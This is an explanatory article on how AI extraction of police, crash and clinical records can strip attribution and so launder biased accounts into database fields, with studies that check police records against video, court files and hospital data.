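# How AI extraction turns biased institutional records into apparent fact

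## How one person's account becomes a database entry

Police officers, nurses, doctors and other staff write accounts of events as part of their jobs, and their employers keep these accounts as institutional records. Examples include police reports, crash reports and clinical notes. The person who wrote a record is its record author. Insurers, courts, researchers and government agencies later use the records for their own purposes, and some now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to read them.

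Extraction means using software to turn free text into fields, labels or summaries. It makes thousands of narratives countable at far lower cost than human readers. It can also drop attribution, the part of a statement that shows who asserted it and on what basis. When attribution, doubt or dispute disappears between the record and the output, one party's account reads as established fact. This loss is called laundering, and it can happen without anyone being dishonest.

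Author bias is any systematic slant that comes from the author's viewpoint, interests, beliefs or limited access to the event. For example, an officer who reaches a crash after the ambulance has taken the pedestrian away hears only the driver's account, so the report will probably favor the driver even if the officer is fair-minded.

### Who writes the records, and for whom

Crash reports are the most standardized of these documents. The Texas Administrative Code's *Reporting by Investigating Officers* gives an officer 10 days to file a report on a form called the CR-3, online since September 2019. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Instructions to Police for Reporting Crashes* (2024) has about fifty numbered entries for vehicles, drivers and other persons alone, many with their own sheet of codes. The form's designers left room for doubt by including a free-text box headed "Investigator's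 Narrative Opinion of What Happened" and by separating factors that contributed to the crash from factors that "may have" contributed. A Texas A&M Transportation Institute tip card (2022) advises officers to put contributing factors, direction of travel and area of impact in the narrative, and to leave out everyone's name.

Other police reports vary far more. To study American gun violence, the psychologist C. Dominik Güss and two colleagues requested 320 police reports and received 95 (Güss, Tuason and Devine, 2020, *Problems With Police Reports as Data Sources*). Most ran from 3 to 182 pages, and one had 589. One officer noted not having interviewed the victims, the witnesses or the suspect. Another wrote that there were "no cooperating witnesses" and gave no reason, so the researchers could not tell whether the witnesses feared the gunman, were in shock or distrusted the police. They judged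 the reports useful on victims, bystanders and the scene but poor on the shooters, so they relied on news coverage and other archives for information about them.

Schade and Thielgen (2022), two academics at a German police university, replied that the researchers had expected the wrong thing. In a commentary with the same main title, *Problems With Police Reports as Data Sources*, they point out that officers write for investigators and prosecutors, in legal categories, under time pressure, and often from memory and notes at the end of a shift. The officer may have fought the suspect, watched a colleague do so, or only interviewed people afterwards, and the report will differ accordingly. Officers who have decided that a suspect is guilty tend to look for evidence that confirms it, and officers who may have broken the law themselves have a reason to leave that out. The commentary draws on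 general research into memory and judgement and does not compare reports with events, so it gives reason to expect slant but does not estimate how much. Schade and Thielgen also note that officers' training and routine may help them describe a crime scene better than a civilian would.

Supervisors read the reports too. Trace (2002), in *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'*, a review of studies of law-enforcement paperwork, repeats a scene from the sociologist John Van Maanen's fieldwork. An officer handed his reports on an incident to his sergeant, who told him to write that the kick to the face had come before the patrol wagon, because otherwise he would face a brutality complaint. After some discussion and two rewrites, the sergeant approved the report. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it does show that even the recorded order of events can depend on the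 reader the author has in mind. Trace also cites the linguist Malcolm Coulthard, who found that some interview records police had composed from memory looked more like a linguist's verbatim transcript than records actually made during the interview did, so lifelike detail is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Garfinkel's clinic files

Medical records have the same mix of readers. The classic study is a 1967 essay by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, written with Egon Bittner, on "good" organizational reasons for "bad" clinic records. *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (2000), its German translation, begins with a failed attempt to collect data. Garfinkel's team wanted to learn how a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose which applicants to treat. Coders with sociology degrees went through 661 cases and recorded for each item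 whether they had read the answer in the file, inferred it with confidence, inferred it without confidence, or found nothing.

The patient's sex could be read directly in 99.5% of cases and occupation in 39%. Motivation for therapy, which one might expect to matter to the choice, could be read directly in 28.4% of cases, inferred with confidence in 28.3% and inferred with low confidence in 11.3%. The remaining 32% gave no basis for inferring it.

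Some of the gaps arose because a clerk can record a patient's age and sex with almost no effort, while a work history takes time to ask about. But Garfinkel thought that more clerks would not solve the problem, because staff kept the files for a different purpose from the one his coders had in mind. He distinguished two ways of reading a file. An actuarial reader treats it like a record of instalment payments, with standard terms that any instructed person can follow and omissions that are immediately obvious. A contractual reader treats it as material that staff could later use to show, if challenged, that the clinic and the patient had dealt with each other properly. The files were very poor as actuarial records but made sense as contractual ones, at least to colleagues who knew the people involved, the clinic's habits and what usually went unwritten.

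The counts of missing items are measurements, but the contractual reading is Garfinkel's interpretation of one clinic's paper files. A later study, Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, fits that interpretation. It found that most of the nurses' administrative paperwork entered the patient's medical record but most of their clinical notes did not, even though the nurses found the clinical notes most useful.

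Garfinkel also noticed a problem that applies directly to databases, which is that conscientious employees can distort a case by following the form. Suppose a form allows only "yes" or "no", and a clinician knows that either answer would misdescribe the patient. A note in the margin would help, but the same problem arises for many questions and many patients, and nobody can annotate them all, so the clinician ticks one of the boxes.

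### From narrative to field

Extraction repeats that step with a model in the clinician's place. The following crash narrative is invented, and no real crash lies behind it:

> Driver stated he was travelling about 30 mph when the pedestrian, in dark clothing, ran out from between parked cars. Pedestrian was taken to hospital before she could be interviewed. No witnesses located.

The process starts when an agency exports a document's narrative as plain text, often separately from the coded boxes on the same form. For *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026) had to rejoin the two using Arkansas data. They matched 4,194 crashes from 5,587 fatal-crash narratives and 5,889 structured records.

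Next, someone writes a prompt, which tells the model what to do, and lists the fields to fill. Bharati and colleagues gave six leading models an identical prompt with no worked examples and had them code six attributes of each crash, including the manner of collision, the light and the road surface. The designer can also restrict the answers. *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives* (2025) put the permitted categories in the prompt so that the answers would conform to the dataset's coding rules. This makes the output tidy, but it also means that the designer decides what kinds of thing a crash can consist of before the model reads the narrative.

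Suppose the list for the invented crash has three fields: speed, pedestrian action and contributing factor. The model returns "speed = 30, pedestrian action = ran into road, contributing factor = dark clothing". A program writes those values into a database as one row among thousands, and from then on most users see that row instead of the original account.

In the last step, people use the database to make decisions. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses its national crash databases to set safety priorities, follow trends and judge whether vehicle standards work. Cities, insurers and researchers use crash data for their own purposes. A city whose database records many pedestrians in dark clothing might pay for a reflective-armband campaign. If the designer had included a field for blocked sightlines, the same narratives might have led the city to remove some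 parking spaces instead.

### What the three fields leave out

| Words in the invented narrative | Database entry | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| "Driver stated he was travelling about 30 mph" | speed = 30 | The speaker, who has an interest in the answer, and the "about" |
| "ran out from between parked cars" | pedestrian action = ran into road | The speaker again, and the parked cars |
| "in dark clothing" | contributing factor = dark clothing | The fact that nobody in the narrative blamed the clothing |
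| "taken to hospital before she could be interviewed. No witnesses located." | none | The absence of any account but the driver's |

The last row matters most because it determines how much readers can rely on the others. Someone reading the narrative can see that the officer heard only one side and discount the account accordingly, but the database leaves that information out.

It is less clear who reported the dark clothing than who reported the speed. "Driver stated" may cover the whole sentence, which would make the clothing part of his account, or the officer may have seen the pedestrian before the ambulance left. Either way, someone chose to mention her clothes, and no one mentioned the car's headlights, the speed limit or whether the driver was looking at a phone. An extraction system can only work with the details in the report.

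Real code lists have a similar effect. NHTSA's survey form on its model crash-reporting standard lists actions by which a pedestrian or cyclist may have contributed to a crash, and the officer may select up to two. They include "Dart/Dash" and a code for people who were not visible, with dark clothing as its first example. The accompanying definition makes clear that the entry rests on the officer's judgement, but the code that gets passed on is only two words long. In comments to the agency, Smart Growth America (2023), a US planning and transport group, passed on cyclists' objections that "Dart/Dash" implies recklessness and that the clothing code suggests a legal choice may have caused the crash. The *Pedestrian Safety Guide and Countermeasure Selection System* defines "Dart/Dash" more mildly than the name suggests. Its definition covers a pedestrian who "walked or ran" into the road,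 though someone who knows only the label would probably not guess that it includes walking. It also allows that something may have blocked the motorist's view until the last instant.

The problem predates AI, since officers have long ticked such boxes themselves and Garfinkel's human coders drew hundreds of inferences. But the officer's free text is the part of the form with room for "driver stated", and AI extraction turns that text into database fields. Extraction is useful because manual review is slow and narratives contain facts that the boxes miss or get wrong. For these reasons, *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (2025) used models to search Kentucky narratives for secondary crashes, the ones that follow from an earlier crash. Whether the database preserves attribution depends largely on its list of fields. Garfinkel's coders kept a column for how they knew each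 thing, and a database could have one too.

### Copying and inventing

One way a false value can get into the database is that a model invents it. The fictional narrative contains no information about the light, so a model that read "dark clothing" and returned "light condition = dark" would have made that value up. Anyone who compared the field with the text could catch the error.

A model may also copy faithfully from a source that is wrong or slanted. Suppose a camera across the street recorded the car at 42 mph and the pedestrian walking. "Speed = 30" would then be false, even though the model copied the figure correctly from the narrative. A grounding check, which compares the output with its source, would pass "30" and reject a hallucinated "42", although 42 would be correct. The driver may also have told the truth, and removing his name from the claim doesn't make it false, but readers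 can then no longer judge how far to trust it.

The entry "Contributing factor = dark clothing" falls between the two failures. The narrative mentions dark clothing, but the claim that it was a contributing factor comes only from the field's heading.

In the Arkansas benchmark, Bharati and colleagues scored the models by their agreement with the official database. Agreement was highest on how the vehicles collided and whether the crash involved someone outside a vehicle, and lowest on light, road surface and work zones. It varied more between attributes than between models. One plausible reason for the low agreement is that officers don't repeat in the narrative what they have already coded in a box. But the official codes come out of the same reporting process as the narratives, so high agreement would show only that a model had reproduced the official version of the crash, not that this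 version was correct.

### Four meanings of "amplify"

The complaint that AI amplifies the bias in records can mean four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Extraction can make the wording of an account firmer. For example, "Stated he was travelling about 30 mph" becomes "30", a change anyone can verify by comparing the two texts.

It can mean a larger effect on the reader. A claims adjuster who sees only the three fields may blame the pedestrian more than one who sees the whole narrative. But this may not happen if adjusters have learned to assume that such fields come from drivers. To find out, somebody has to give the different versions to different readers and record their judgements, because comparing the texts doesn't show how readers respond to them.

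A third meaning is use in more decisions. An adjuster might read the narrative once, for one claim, whereas the field is used in every count, map and risk score built from the database. The total harm from biased entries grows with the number of uses, even if the bias in each entry stays the same size, the wording is no firmer and no reader is more persuaded. The benefit of a correct entry grows in the same way.

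Finally, the output can end up in later records. An insurer's system summarises the crash as "pedestrian ran into road", an employee pastes the summary into a claim file, and a hospital's lawyer quotes the claim file in a letter. A model that reads all three documents receives three matching accounts, though all of them come from the driver. Garfinkel saw the same problem with paper files in the clinic he studied. When the same thing appeared twice in a patient's file, the later entry might have repeated the earlier one or confirmed it, and only staff who knew who had written each entry and why could tell which.

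## Police records checked against video, courts and outside counts

Checking whether a police record is accurate requires a source that the record's author did not write, such as a video, a court file or a newspaper's count. Three documents that all repeat one driver's account can't show whether the driver was right. Researchers have compared a few kinds of police record with independent sources, mostly in the United States. Their results don't give a general error rate for police reports, because each comparison tests one kind of entry in one place.

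A police record can go wrong in four ways that look much alike in a database. In an omission, the officer leaves out a fact or files nothing. A careless error is an unintended wrong entry, such as a mistyped badge number. Motivated slant is author bias from interests or beliefs rather than from a limited view of the event. Falsification is knowingly entering something false. Comparing two sources can reveal a gap or a wrong entry, but a disagreement alone doesn't distinguish a typing mistake from a lie. Telling them apart takes evidence about the person, such as an admission or the failure of every innocent explanation.

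### Stops with no report

The most thorough comparison with video comes from New York, where a court approved it. In 2013 a federal court ruled that the New York City Police Department (NYPD) was stopping and frisking people unconstitutionally, and it appointed a monitor to oversee reforms. Officers must now film nearly all street encounters and file a report on every person they stop. Legally, a person has been stopped if they would not reasonably feel free to leave. The current monitor, Mylan Denerstein, gave the court a study by Kathleen Doherty and Annie Chen of the City University of New York that used video to check whether officers had filed the required reports (Denerstein 2025, *CUNY ISLG Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk*).

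Officers made 1,542,471 recordings between March 16 and May 15, 2022. An algorithm grouped those that seemed to show the same incident, and the researchers drew random samples according to how officers had labelled the footage. Their main sample contained 1,453 encounters that an officer had labelled as a stop or that had a stop report attached. Research assistants coded what happened to each person in the footage, and a team of twelve retired New York judges decided who had been free to leave, with two judges having to agree. For a quarter of the people in this sample, the first two judges disagreed about the type of encounter or its lawfulness, and a third judge reviewed the case.

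The officers dealt with 4,116 people and stopped 1,569 of them. They filed no report for 365 (23%) of the people they stopped. In 272 of those 365 cases, at least one officer had labelled the video as a stop, so someone at the scene had recognised it as one. The other 93 people were with someone whose stop the officers did report.

Before counting a stop report as missing, the researchers checked every unmatched report that an officer at the scene had dated within a 48-hour window of the encounter. They found 26 that the first round of matching had missed, for reasons such as a wrong date or time. These would otherwise have been counted as omissions.

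The averages don't suggest that officers were hiding their worst stops. The judges found 71% of the unreported stops constitutional, compared with 72% of the reported ones, and the share of Black and Hispanic people was slightly lower among the unreported stops (86% against 90%). The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the judges could read the officer's written explanation only when there was one.

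The unreported stops differed in other ways. Officers handcuffed 62% of people in unreported stops and 46% in reported ones, and used force on 21% and 16% respectively. This is partly because unreported stops ended in arrest more often, and an arrest produces its own report. The stop reports alone would give a handcuffing rate of 46%, but the rate across all stops in the sample was 49%.

The 23% also covers only encounters that officers had already marked as stops. They marked about 200,000 others in those two months as low-level encounters, such as asking a bystander for information. The judges reviewed 622 of these and found an unreported stop in 3%. About 62% of the low-level encounters that the researchers sampled met the study's criteria, so a simple projection gives about 3,700 such encounters with an unreported stop, more than the 3,398 encounters in the entire pool behind the main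 sample. The projection rests on roughly twenty encounters and could be well off, but it suggests that the stop files lack many more people than the headline figure implies. Selection into the record, the process that determines which events and people staff write up, can distort any statistic later computed from the files.

More recent figures are lower. *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD's Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* (Denerstein, 2026) put unreported stops at 18% in the last quarter of 2025, down from 27% a year earlier and 47% in the third quarter of 2024. The 18% is 7 stops out of 38, so one more missing report would have made it 21%. An earlier report, *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, February 2026), gave a steadier annual comparison, in which officers documented 61% of the stops in the 2024 audits and 71% in the 2025 audits. The monitor's auditors find stops by sampling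 videos with other labels, including "investigative encounter", so these numbers don't continue the 23% series.

Neither method detects stops in which the officer left the camera off and filed nothing. Denerstein's team says it can't estimate how many there are.

### What supervisors approve

Supervisors review the stops that officers do report. Among 1,178 reported stops in the 2022 sample, supervisors decided that the officer had lacked reasonable suspicion in 11, while the retired judges decided this in 117.

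The gap persisted through 2025. Denerstein compared the two sets of verdicts on the same stops from the first half of the year and found that supervisors had judged 1% unlawful, while the monitor's team had judged 11% unlawful. In the last quarter, the figures were 2% and 9%. The gap was wider for frisks (8% and 24%) and searches (8% and 25%).

These are legal judgements about an event, and competent people can differ over them, as the judges did. But an unusually strict monitor can't fully explain the gap, because the NYPD's own Quality Assurance Section found 8% of stops unlawful in the first half of 2025, far closer to the monitor's figure than to the supervisors'. Supervisors may be reluctant to fault officers they work with, may not know the law well, or may sign quickly, and the comparison doesn't show which of these is responsible. Local commands also took no action on 97 of the 305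 stops that the department's auditors called unlawful, and rejected the finding in 29.

If a supervisor approves 98% of stops, an "approved" field in data extracted from these files does little to distinguish good stops from bad ones.

In the 2022 study, the judges found 11% of stops unconstitutional when a call or a witness had prompted them, and 46% when the officer had acted on his or her own observations. A call usually leaves a record made by someone else, such as a dispatch log. When the officer initiates the stop, the stop report may be the only account of what the officer saw beforehand, so the stops that most often failed review were also the ones whose records had the least outside support.

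### The tickets without a match

A traffic ticket from a Connecticut state trooper should create two records. The trooper reports the stop, with the driver's race and ethnicity, to a database the state uses to detect racial profiling, and the ticket goes to the court system's Centralized Infractions Bureau. An analyst can look for omissions and conflicts through record linkage, which means matching entries about the same event or person in two separate sources.

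In 2018 the Connecticut State Police found that four troopers had entered false stops, but did not disclose the finding, which Hearst Connecticut Media uncovered in 2022. According to CT Mirror, the four had fabricated hundreds of tickets to get better assignments, pay increases, promotions and specialty vehicles. University of Connecticut analysts who work on the state's racial profiling project then checked 804,063 police infraction records from 2014 to 2021 against the court system's records. They could not match 25,966 of them, or 3.2%, to any ticket.

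When the audit came out in June 2023, Connecticut Public (2023) reported that the analysts had "a high level of confidence" that at least those 25,966 records were falsified. With looser criteria, the number rose to 58,553. Ken Barone, one of the analysts, reasoned that any ticket a trooper reports writing must also appear in court records. The analysts called a record "falsified" if it did not reflect a real stop, whether or not the trooper meant to deceive, but most readers take the word to mean a lie. The State Police's two top officials retired under the scrutiny that followed.

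Barone's reasoning holds only if every genuine ticket reaches the court database, and some don't. The governor appointed Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate, and her team reported in February 2024. In *'Witch hunt.' Investigation clears most state troopers of writing false tickets*, Craven (2024) lists several of Daly's explanations for the unmatched records. Some were non-moving violations or "town tickets", which never enter the court's database. Others came from poor training, sloppy data entry or dispatchers' misunderstandings. Electronic ticket printers and patrol-car terminals had also failed.

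One case falls between the categories. A trooper may have logged verbal warnings as infractions to appear more productive to supervisors. The stops and drivers in such entries would be real, but the outcomes would be false.

Daly's team concluded that 74 of the 81 active troopers and constables under suspicion had probably not acted intentionally, and it referred six troopers and one constable to internal affairs. Barone told Connecticut Public's *Auditor says latest report 'confirmed our findings' in CT State Police ticket* (2024) that Daly's findings confirmed the audit, which he now said had found records with a high likelihood of being "false or inaccurate". The troopers' union called the same report vindication. Both had a point, because the audit had shown that the data were bad and the investigators had found that probably few of the troopers had lied.

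Daly's report also has limits. Her team relied on the State Police's own reconciliation of the records, so the organisation under suspicion supplied much of the evidence that cleared its members. The team did not examine whether officers had deliberately kept stops out of the profiling database. Its conclusion about the 74 concerns only officers still in service. As CT Mirror reported, the analysts had narrowed a list of 311 troopers with significant discrepancies to the 130 with the worst, and some of the officers they flagged had retired. Prosecutors added few facts, and their decisions not to bring charges don't show that the records were accurate. Insurance Journal's *No State Charges for Connecticut Troopers Cited in False Ticket Data Probe* (2024) covers the state's decision, and Governing's *Feds Close Investigation into Connecticut's Fake Traffic Tickets* reports that the federal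 criminal case ended that August with seven officers still facing possible discipline.

The effect on the state's racial statistics was small. The analysts reported that unmatched records more often named white drivers and that tickets missing from the profiling database more often went to Black or Hispanic drivers. Both errors would make the database overstate the white share of ticketed drivers. But the 25,966 unmatched records were only 3.2% of the total. If, for example, 70% of the recorded drivers were white, and every unmatched record was false and named a white driver, deleting them all would lower the white share to 69%. Daly's team found no evidence that anyone had meant to skew the data.

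The timing of the checks also mattered. The New York researchers looked for misfiled reports before publishing a count. The Connecticut analysts gave the State Police a full copy of the audit in April 2023, but according to Barone, police officials didn't start examining the data in detail until about a month after the audit was published. By then, the claim of mass falsification had made national news.

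Still, some officers may invent records. In a separate case in Hartford, Connecticut Public (2023) reported that internal investigators accused a city officer of logging nearly 200 traffic stops that nobody could verify and claiming 31 more citations than he had issued. According to the investigators, he admitted falsifying his figures and said he hadn't wanted to disappoint his supervisors. His admission is evidence of intent, which matching two databases can't provide. It also points to a motive that the four troopers of 2018 seem to have shared, which was to look productive, since the number of stops an officer records counts as a measure of the officer's work.

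### Reports before and after the video

Officers can also look for errors in their own reports by checking them against video. In *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy* (2015), Dawes and colleagues had 11 officers write use-of-force reports from memory, show what they could recall, and then amend the reports after watching video of the event. Each officer's original report is compared with the same officer's amended version, so differences in writing skill between officers don't matter. The amendments reveal omissions and honest mistakes that the officer is willing to correct.

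The method is much worse at detecting dishonesty. An officer who lied in the first version learns from the video which lies the camera could expose. If both versions share the same slant, the amendments won't reveal it. A sample of 11 officers is also too small to show how often reports in general contain such errors.

Amending a report also changes its value as evidence. A report written from memory and a video are separate sources, so each can corroborate the other. Once the officer has watched the footage, any agreement is partly the result of copying, as it is when software drafts the report from the camera's audio. An officer who replaces a mistaken belief with what the video shows also removes that belief from the file. The belief may matter because American law judges force partly by what a reasonable officer would have perceived at that moment.

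Video is also an incomplete account of an event. NYPD recordings start with a 30- or 60-second buffer that has no sound, so the words that set off an encounter may be missing. Doherty and Chen usually could not tell from footage alone how a stop had begun, so they had to turn to stop reports and dispatch records. The stop reports also recorded a small number of frisks and searches that were not visible on camera. Viewers bring expectations to the footage too, and reading the officer's report first may shape what they think they see.

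### Nine miles per hour over the limit

Sometimes no outside source exists to check any single record, but a pattern across thousands of records can show that some are false. *A Few Bad Apples?* (Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello, 2021) examines speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol, without an independent measurement of drivers' speeds. The fine jumps at 10 mph over the limit, and a disproportionate number of tickets record a speed of exactly 9 mph over.

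Drivers alone are unlikely to cause that pile, because it would then appear in every officer's tickets, and some officers have almost none of it. Lenient officers probably write down a lower speed than they measured, to spare the driver the larger fine. Goncalves and Mello found that officers gave this discount to minority drivers less often than to white drivers, and estimated that 42% of officers discriminated in this way.

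An officer who writes down a lower speed knows the entry is false, though most drivers would call it a favour. The records become biased because some drivers get the favour and others don't. Two drivers who were both going 15 over the limit can be recorded as "9 over" and "15 over", and an analyst who controls for recorded speed would conclude that the second was more reckless. The cluster of tickets at 9 over doesn't show which ones are false, since some drivers really were going that speed. It shows only that the recorded speeds as a whole reflect both how fast people drove and how officers treated them.

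### Killings that death records miss

The largest omission in this group is of deaths from police violence in US mortality statistics. The government compiles these statistics from death certificates, which in these cases coroners and medical examiners write, often with information from the police. *Fatal Police Violence by Race and State in the USA, 1980–2019*, a 2021 *Lancet* paper from the Global Burden of Disease project, compared the statistics with three databases that journalists and volunteers had built largely from news reports and public records. It estimated that police violence killed about 30,800 people from 1980 to 2018 and that the official data had missed about 17,100 of these deaths, or 55%.

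The outside databases cover only recent years, so the researchers had to estimate how much the official system missed in the years when the sources overlapped and apply that estimate to earlier years. Their figures for the 1980s therefore depend much more on the model than those for the 2010s.

The comparison is good at finding omissions but often can't show what caused them. A certifier may describe a gunshot wound without mentioning who fired, or a clerk may miscode a certificate that does. Some certifiers have a stake in how a death is recorded, since in some American counties the sheriff is also the coroner, but the totals can't show how often that matters. The outside count also has gaps, because journalists often learn of a death from a police statement. A killing that the police never announced may be missing from both sources.

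Most of the 17,100 people have a death certificate, and the government counted their deaths, but under another cause, such as ordinary homicide. The official data don't show that a police officer was responsible.

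## Crash reports checked against hospitals, blood tests and witnesses

Hospitals treat people injured on the road whether or not the police know about the crash, so researchers can use hospital records as a list of the injured that doesn't depend on police reports. Comparing the two sets of records shows who is missing from crash reports and which injuries officers have probably coded wrongly. It can't show who caused a crash, because hospital staff don't know facts such as whether the patient had a green light.

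### How an officer fills in the form

Officers rarely see the crashes they report, so they reconstruct events afterwards from the vehicles, the road and what people at the scene tell them. In Ohio, the officer completes a standard form with a short narrative, a diagram and coded boxes about the people, vehicles and events. In a box labelled "Unit in Error", the officer enters the number of the driver, pedestrian or cyclist with "the most causative bearing on the crash", or 99 for another cause. Another box shows where the pedestrian was, including whether they were in a crosswalk. Stiles and Miller (2024) point out in *The built environment and the determination of fault in urban pedestrian crashes* that no box covers how far away the nearest crossing was, and that the state's published dataset omits some of what officers wrote.

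An officer can fill in a crash report only if someone tells the police and the police respond. *Underreporting and selection bias of serious road traffic injuries in auto insurance* (Branion-Calles, Godfreyson and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers in British Columbia can choose whether to attend a nonfatal crash. *Factors affecting the likelihood of reporting road crashes resulting in medical treatment* (Loo and Tsui, 2007) explains that Hong Kong law requires people to report any crash that injures someone, even if a cyclist is hurt hitting an object, but many people don't.

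### Who is missing

A single hospital and its outpatient clinic treat nearly all acute injuries around Umeå, a city in northern Sweden. In *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City*, Björnstig, Bylund and Björnstig (2017) found that the hospital and clinic treated 767 people hurt in public traffic areas in 2013, all of whom belonged in the official police statistics. The police had recorded about 30% of them, including 61% of the car occupants but only 33 of the 420 cyclists (8%). Cyclists made up 55% of the injured people but 14% of those in the police figures. A planner using only police data would see mainly injuries to people in cars, although cyclists took up 58% of the hospital bed days for all vehicle-related injuries.

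Most of these cyclists had not collided with a car. Of the 580 the hospital treated, on and off public roads, 29 had hit a four-wheeled motor vehicle and 88 blamed an icy road. Cyclists who slip on ice have little reason to call the police, so the 8% doesn't mean that police miss 92% of collisions between cars and bicycles.

The Canadian study is more informative about those collisions because it left out falls. Branion-Calles and colleagues linked hospital admissions, police reports and insurance claims for the whole province from 2015 to 2019. Police had records of 61% of hospitalised drivers and 46% of cyclists hospitalised after colliding with a motor vehicle. The gap is much narrower than in Umeå, but police still had no record of more than half of these cyclists.

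| Patients whom researchers looked for in police data | Drivers or car occupants | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umeå, 2013, people hurt in traffic areas (Björnstig and colleagues) | 61% | 59% (19 of 32, on and off public roads) | 8% |
| One Hong Kong hospital, 2004, all crash patients (Loo and Tsui) | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| British Columbia, 2015–2019, people hospitalised after crashes involving motor vehicles (Branion-Calles and colleagues) | 61% | 48% | 46% |

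Loo and Tsui matched patients to police records by identity card number, which makes a mistaken match unlikely. Police had records of only a third of the patients under 16. This is partly because injured children were more often cyclists, but even after the researchers adjusted for this and for injury severity, children's odds of appearing in police data were less than half those of older patients. Most of the missing patients had minor injuries, though about one in nine of them stayed in hospital.

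Among hospitalised pedestrians in British Columbia, those who had recently received income assistance had about three times the odds of being missing from both police and insurance files. But across all the serious pedestrian injuries in the three sources, police had recorded a larger share of injuries to people on income assistance than of injuries to other people, so the police data alone don't have a simple bias against poor people.

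Amoros, Martin and Laumon compared police data with a registry of road injuries in the Rhône county around Lyon in *Under-reporting of road crash casualties in France* (2006). They counted 59,714 casualties from 1997 to 2001, of which the police had recorded 37.7%. Slightly injured people were about a third as likely as severely injured people to appear in police data. Motorcyclists who crashed alone were also about a third as likely to appear as those who crashed with someone else, while crashing alone made much less difference for car occupants. The registry drew on 150 health care facilities, according to the same researchers' presentation, *Road crash casualties in France* (2005), yet it missed some 8,100 casualties who appeared only in the police data.

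Some casualties appear in neither police nor hospital records. Researchers estimate their number with capture-recapture, a method that biologists developed for counting animals. Suppose a hospital has 100 casualties, the police have 60, and 30 people are on both lists. The police list includes 30% of the hospital's casualties. If it also includes 30% of all casualties, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200, and 70 people are on neither list. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. But a severe injury makes a person more likely to be on each list, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low unless researchers adjust for severity. *The actual incidences of road casualties* used correction factors from the Rhône to estimate that France had 400,200 nonfatal road injuries in 2004, against a police count of 108,727. This estimate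 assumes that the Rhône's reporting patterns hold elsewhere in France.

Australian results are similar. A Flinders University news report describes a pilot study of 30,803 people hospitalised with nonfatal road injuries in four states in 2014, of whom 64.5% had a matching crash record. *Understanding road crash injuries* (2024), from the Australian data-linkage network PHRN, reports that three in four cyclists and half of motorcyclists hospitalised with serious injuries in Queensland were missing from crash records. But Angela Watson, who linked five Queensland data sources for her doctoral thesis, *Piecing the puzzle together* (2014), warned that such estimates may be too high, because her method of finding road crashes in health data could include cases that didn't belong. Cyclists and motorcyclists were also easier to identify than other road users from the text of some health records,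 which would exaggerate their share of the missing cases.

Failed matches cause the same problem. In British Columbia, the linkage team could not match about a quarter of police records for seriously injured cyclists and pedestrians to a particular person. Some people who seem to be missing from police files may therefore be recorded there under a misspelled name.

### Crashes the police knew about

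Some crashes are missing from police records even though they were reported. Tin Tin, Woodward and Ameratunga (2013), in *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists*, followed about 2,600 New Zealand cyclists through insurance, hospital and police records. Only 42 of the 120 recorded collisions with motor vehicles were in the police data. In a survey, 44 cyclists said that the police had been told of a collision they'd had in the previous year, and the researchers found 10 of them in the police file. If the cyclists were right, the file's sensitivity, the share of true cases it contained, was 23%. Some may have misremembered the date or assumed that a driver had called the police, but such mistakes would have to be very common to explain why 34 of the 44 were missing.

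*Completeness of police reporting of traffic crashes in Nepal* compared police data with a log of crashes kept by local observers, a check that did not rely on patients' memories or hospital files. The observers logged 110 crashes and noted that police attended 46. The researchers found 16 of the 110 in police data, including three that, according to the observers, police had not attended. Police data therefore contained 13 of the 46 crashes at which the observers had seen police. The numbers are small and come from one place, but they suggest that police attend many crashes that never reach the database.

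Officers also leave facts out of the reports they do file. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, ran a text search for signs of pregnancy over 5.0 million Texas crash narratives, then had an AI model read the narratives the search flagged and a sample of the rest. Each year, they found mentions of at most 3.09% of the pregnant drivers they expected from birth statistics.

### Severity and alcohol

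International guidance recommends that trained hospital staff determine whether an injury is serious. In practice, the officer at the scene often decides, according to *Data Quality and Under-Reporting*, from the World Road Association (PIARC). Police in British Columbia define a major injury as one that requires an overnight hospital stay, so the officer is in effect predicting whether the hospital will keep the person overnight, and researchers can check that prediction.

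About half of the injuries that police classed as serious had no matching hospital admission, and the share was almost the same for drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Failure to identify the person can't explain the result for drivers, because the linkage team identified all of them. Some of the unmatched injuries may have been deaths, since the researchers counted deaths as serious injuries and someone who dies at the roadside is never admitted. An earlier study of the province's drivers, cited by Branion-Calles and colleagues, found that hospitals had admitted 56% of those police classed as severely injured. An officer who sees blood and an ambulance can easily overestimate an injury, and probably has no routine way of learning the diagnosis later.

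Alcohol should be easier to check, since a blood test measures it directly. The officer's entry may rest on a breath test, a smell, slurred speech or an admission. To measure its accuracy, researchers would compare it with drivers' blood results. Sensitivity is the share of drinking drivers whom the officer marked as drinking, and specificity is the share of sober drivers whom the officer left unmarked. Researchers would need blood tests from every driver or a random sample. If hospitals test only patients who seem drunk, the sample will include few drinkers who show no obvious signs, and these are the ones officers are most likely to miss.

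Using only people who appear in both police and hospital files would also distort the sample, probably by overstating how common alcohol is among injured road users. A Danish study, *Understanding traffic crash under-reporting*, found that injuries involving alcohol were more likely to appear in both. Police files may still miss many drunk cyclists. In Umeå, 53 of the 88 cyclists injured between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m. tested positive for alcohol or showed visible signs of it, and the police recorded few injured cyclists of any kind.

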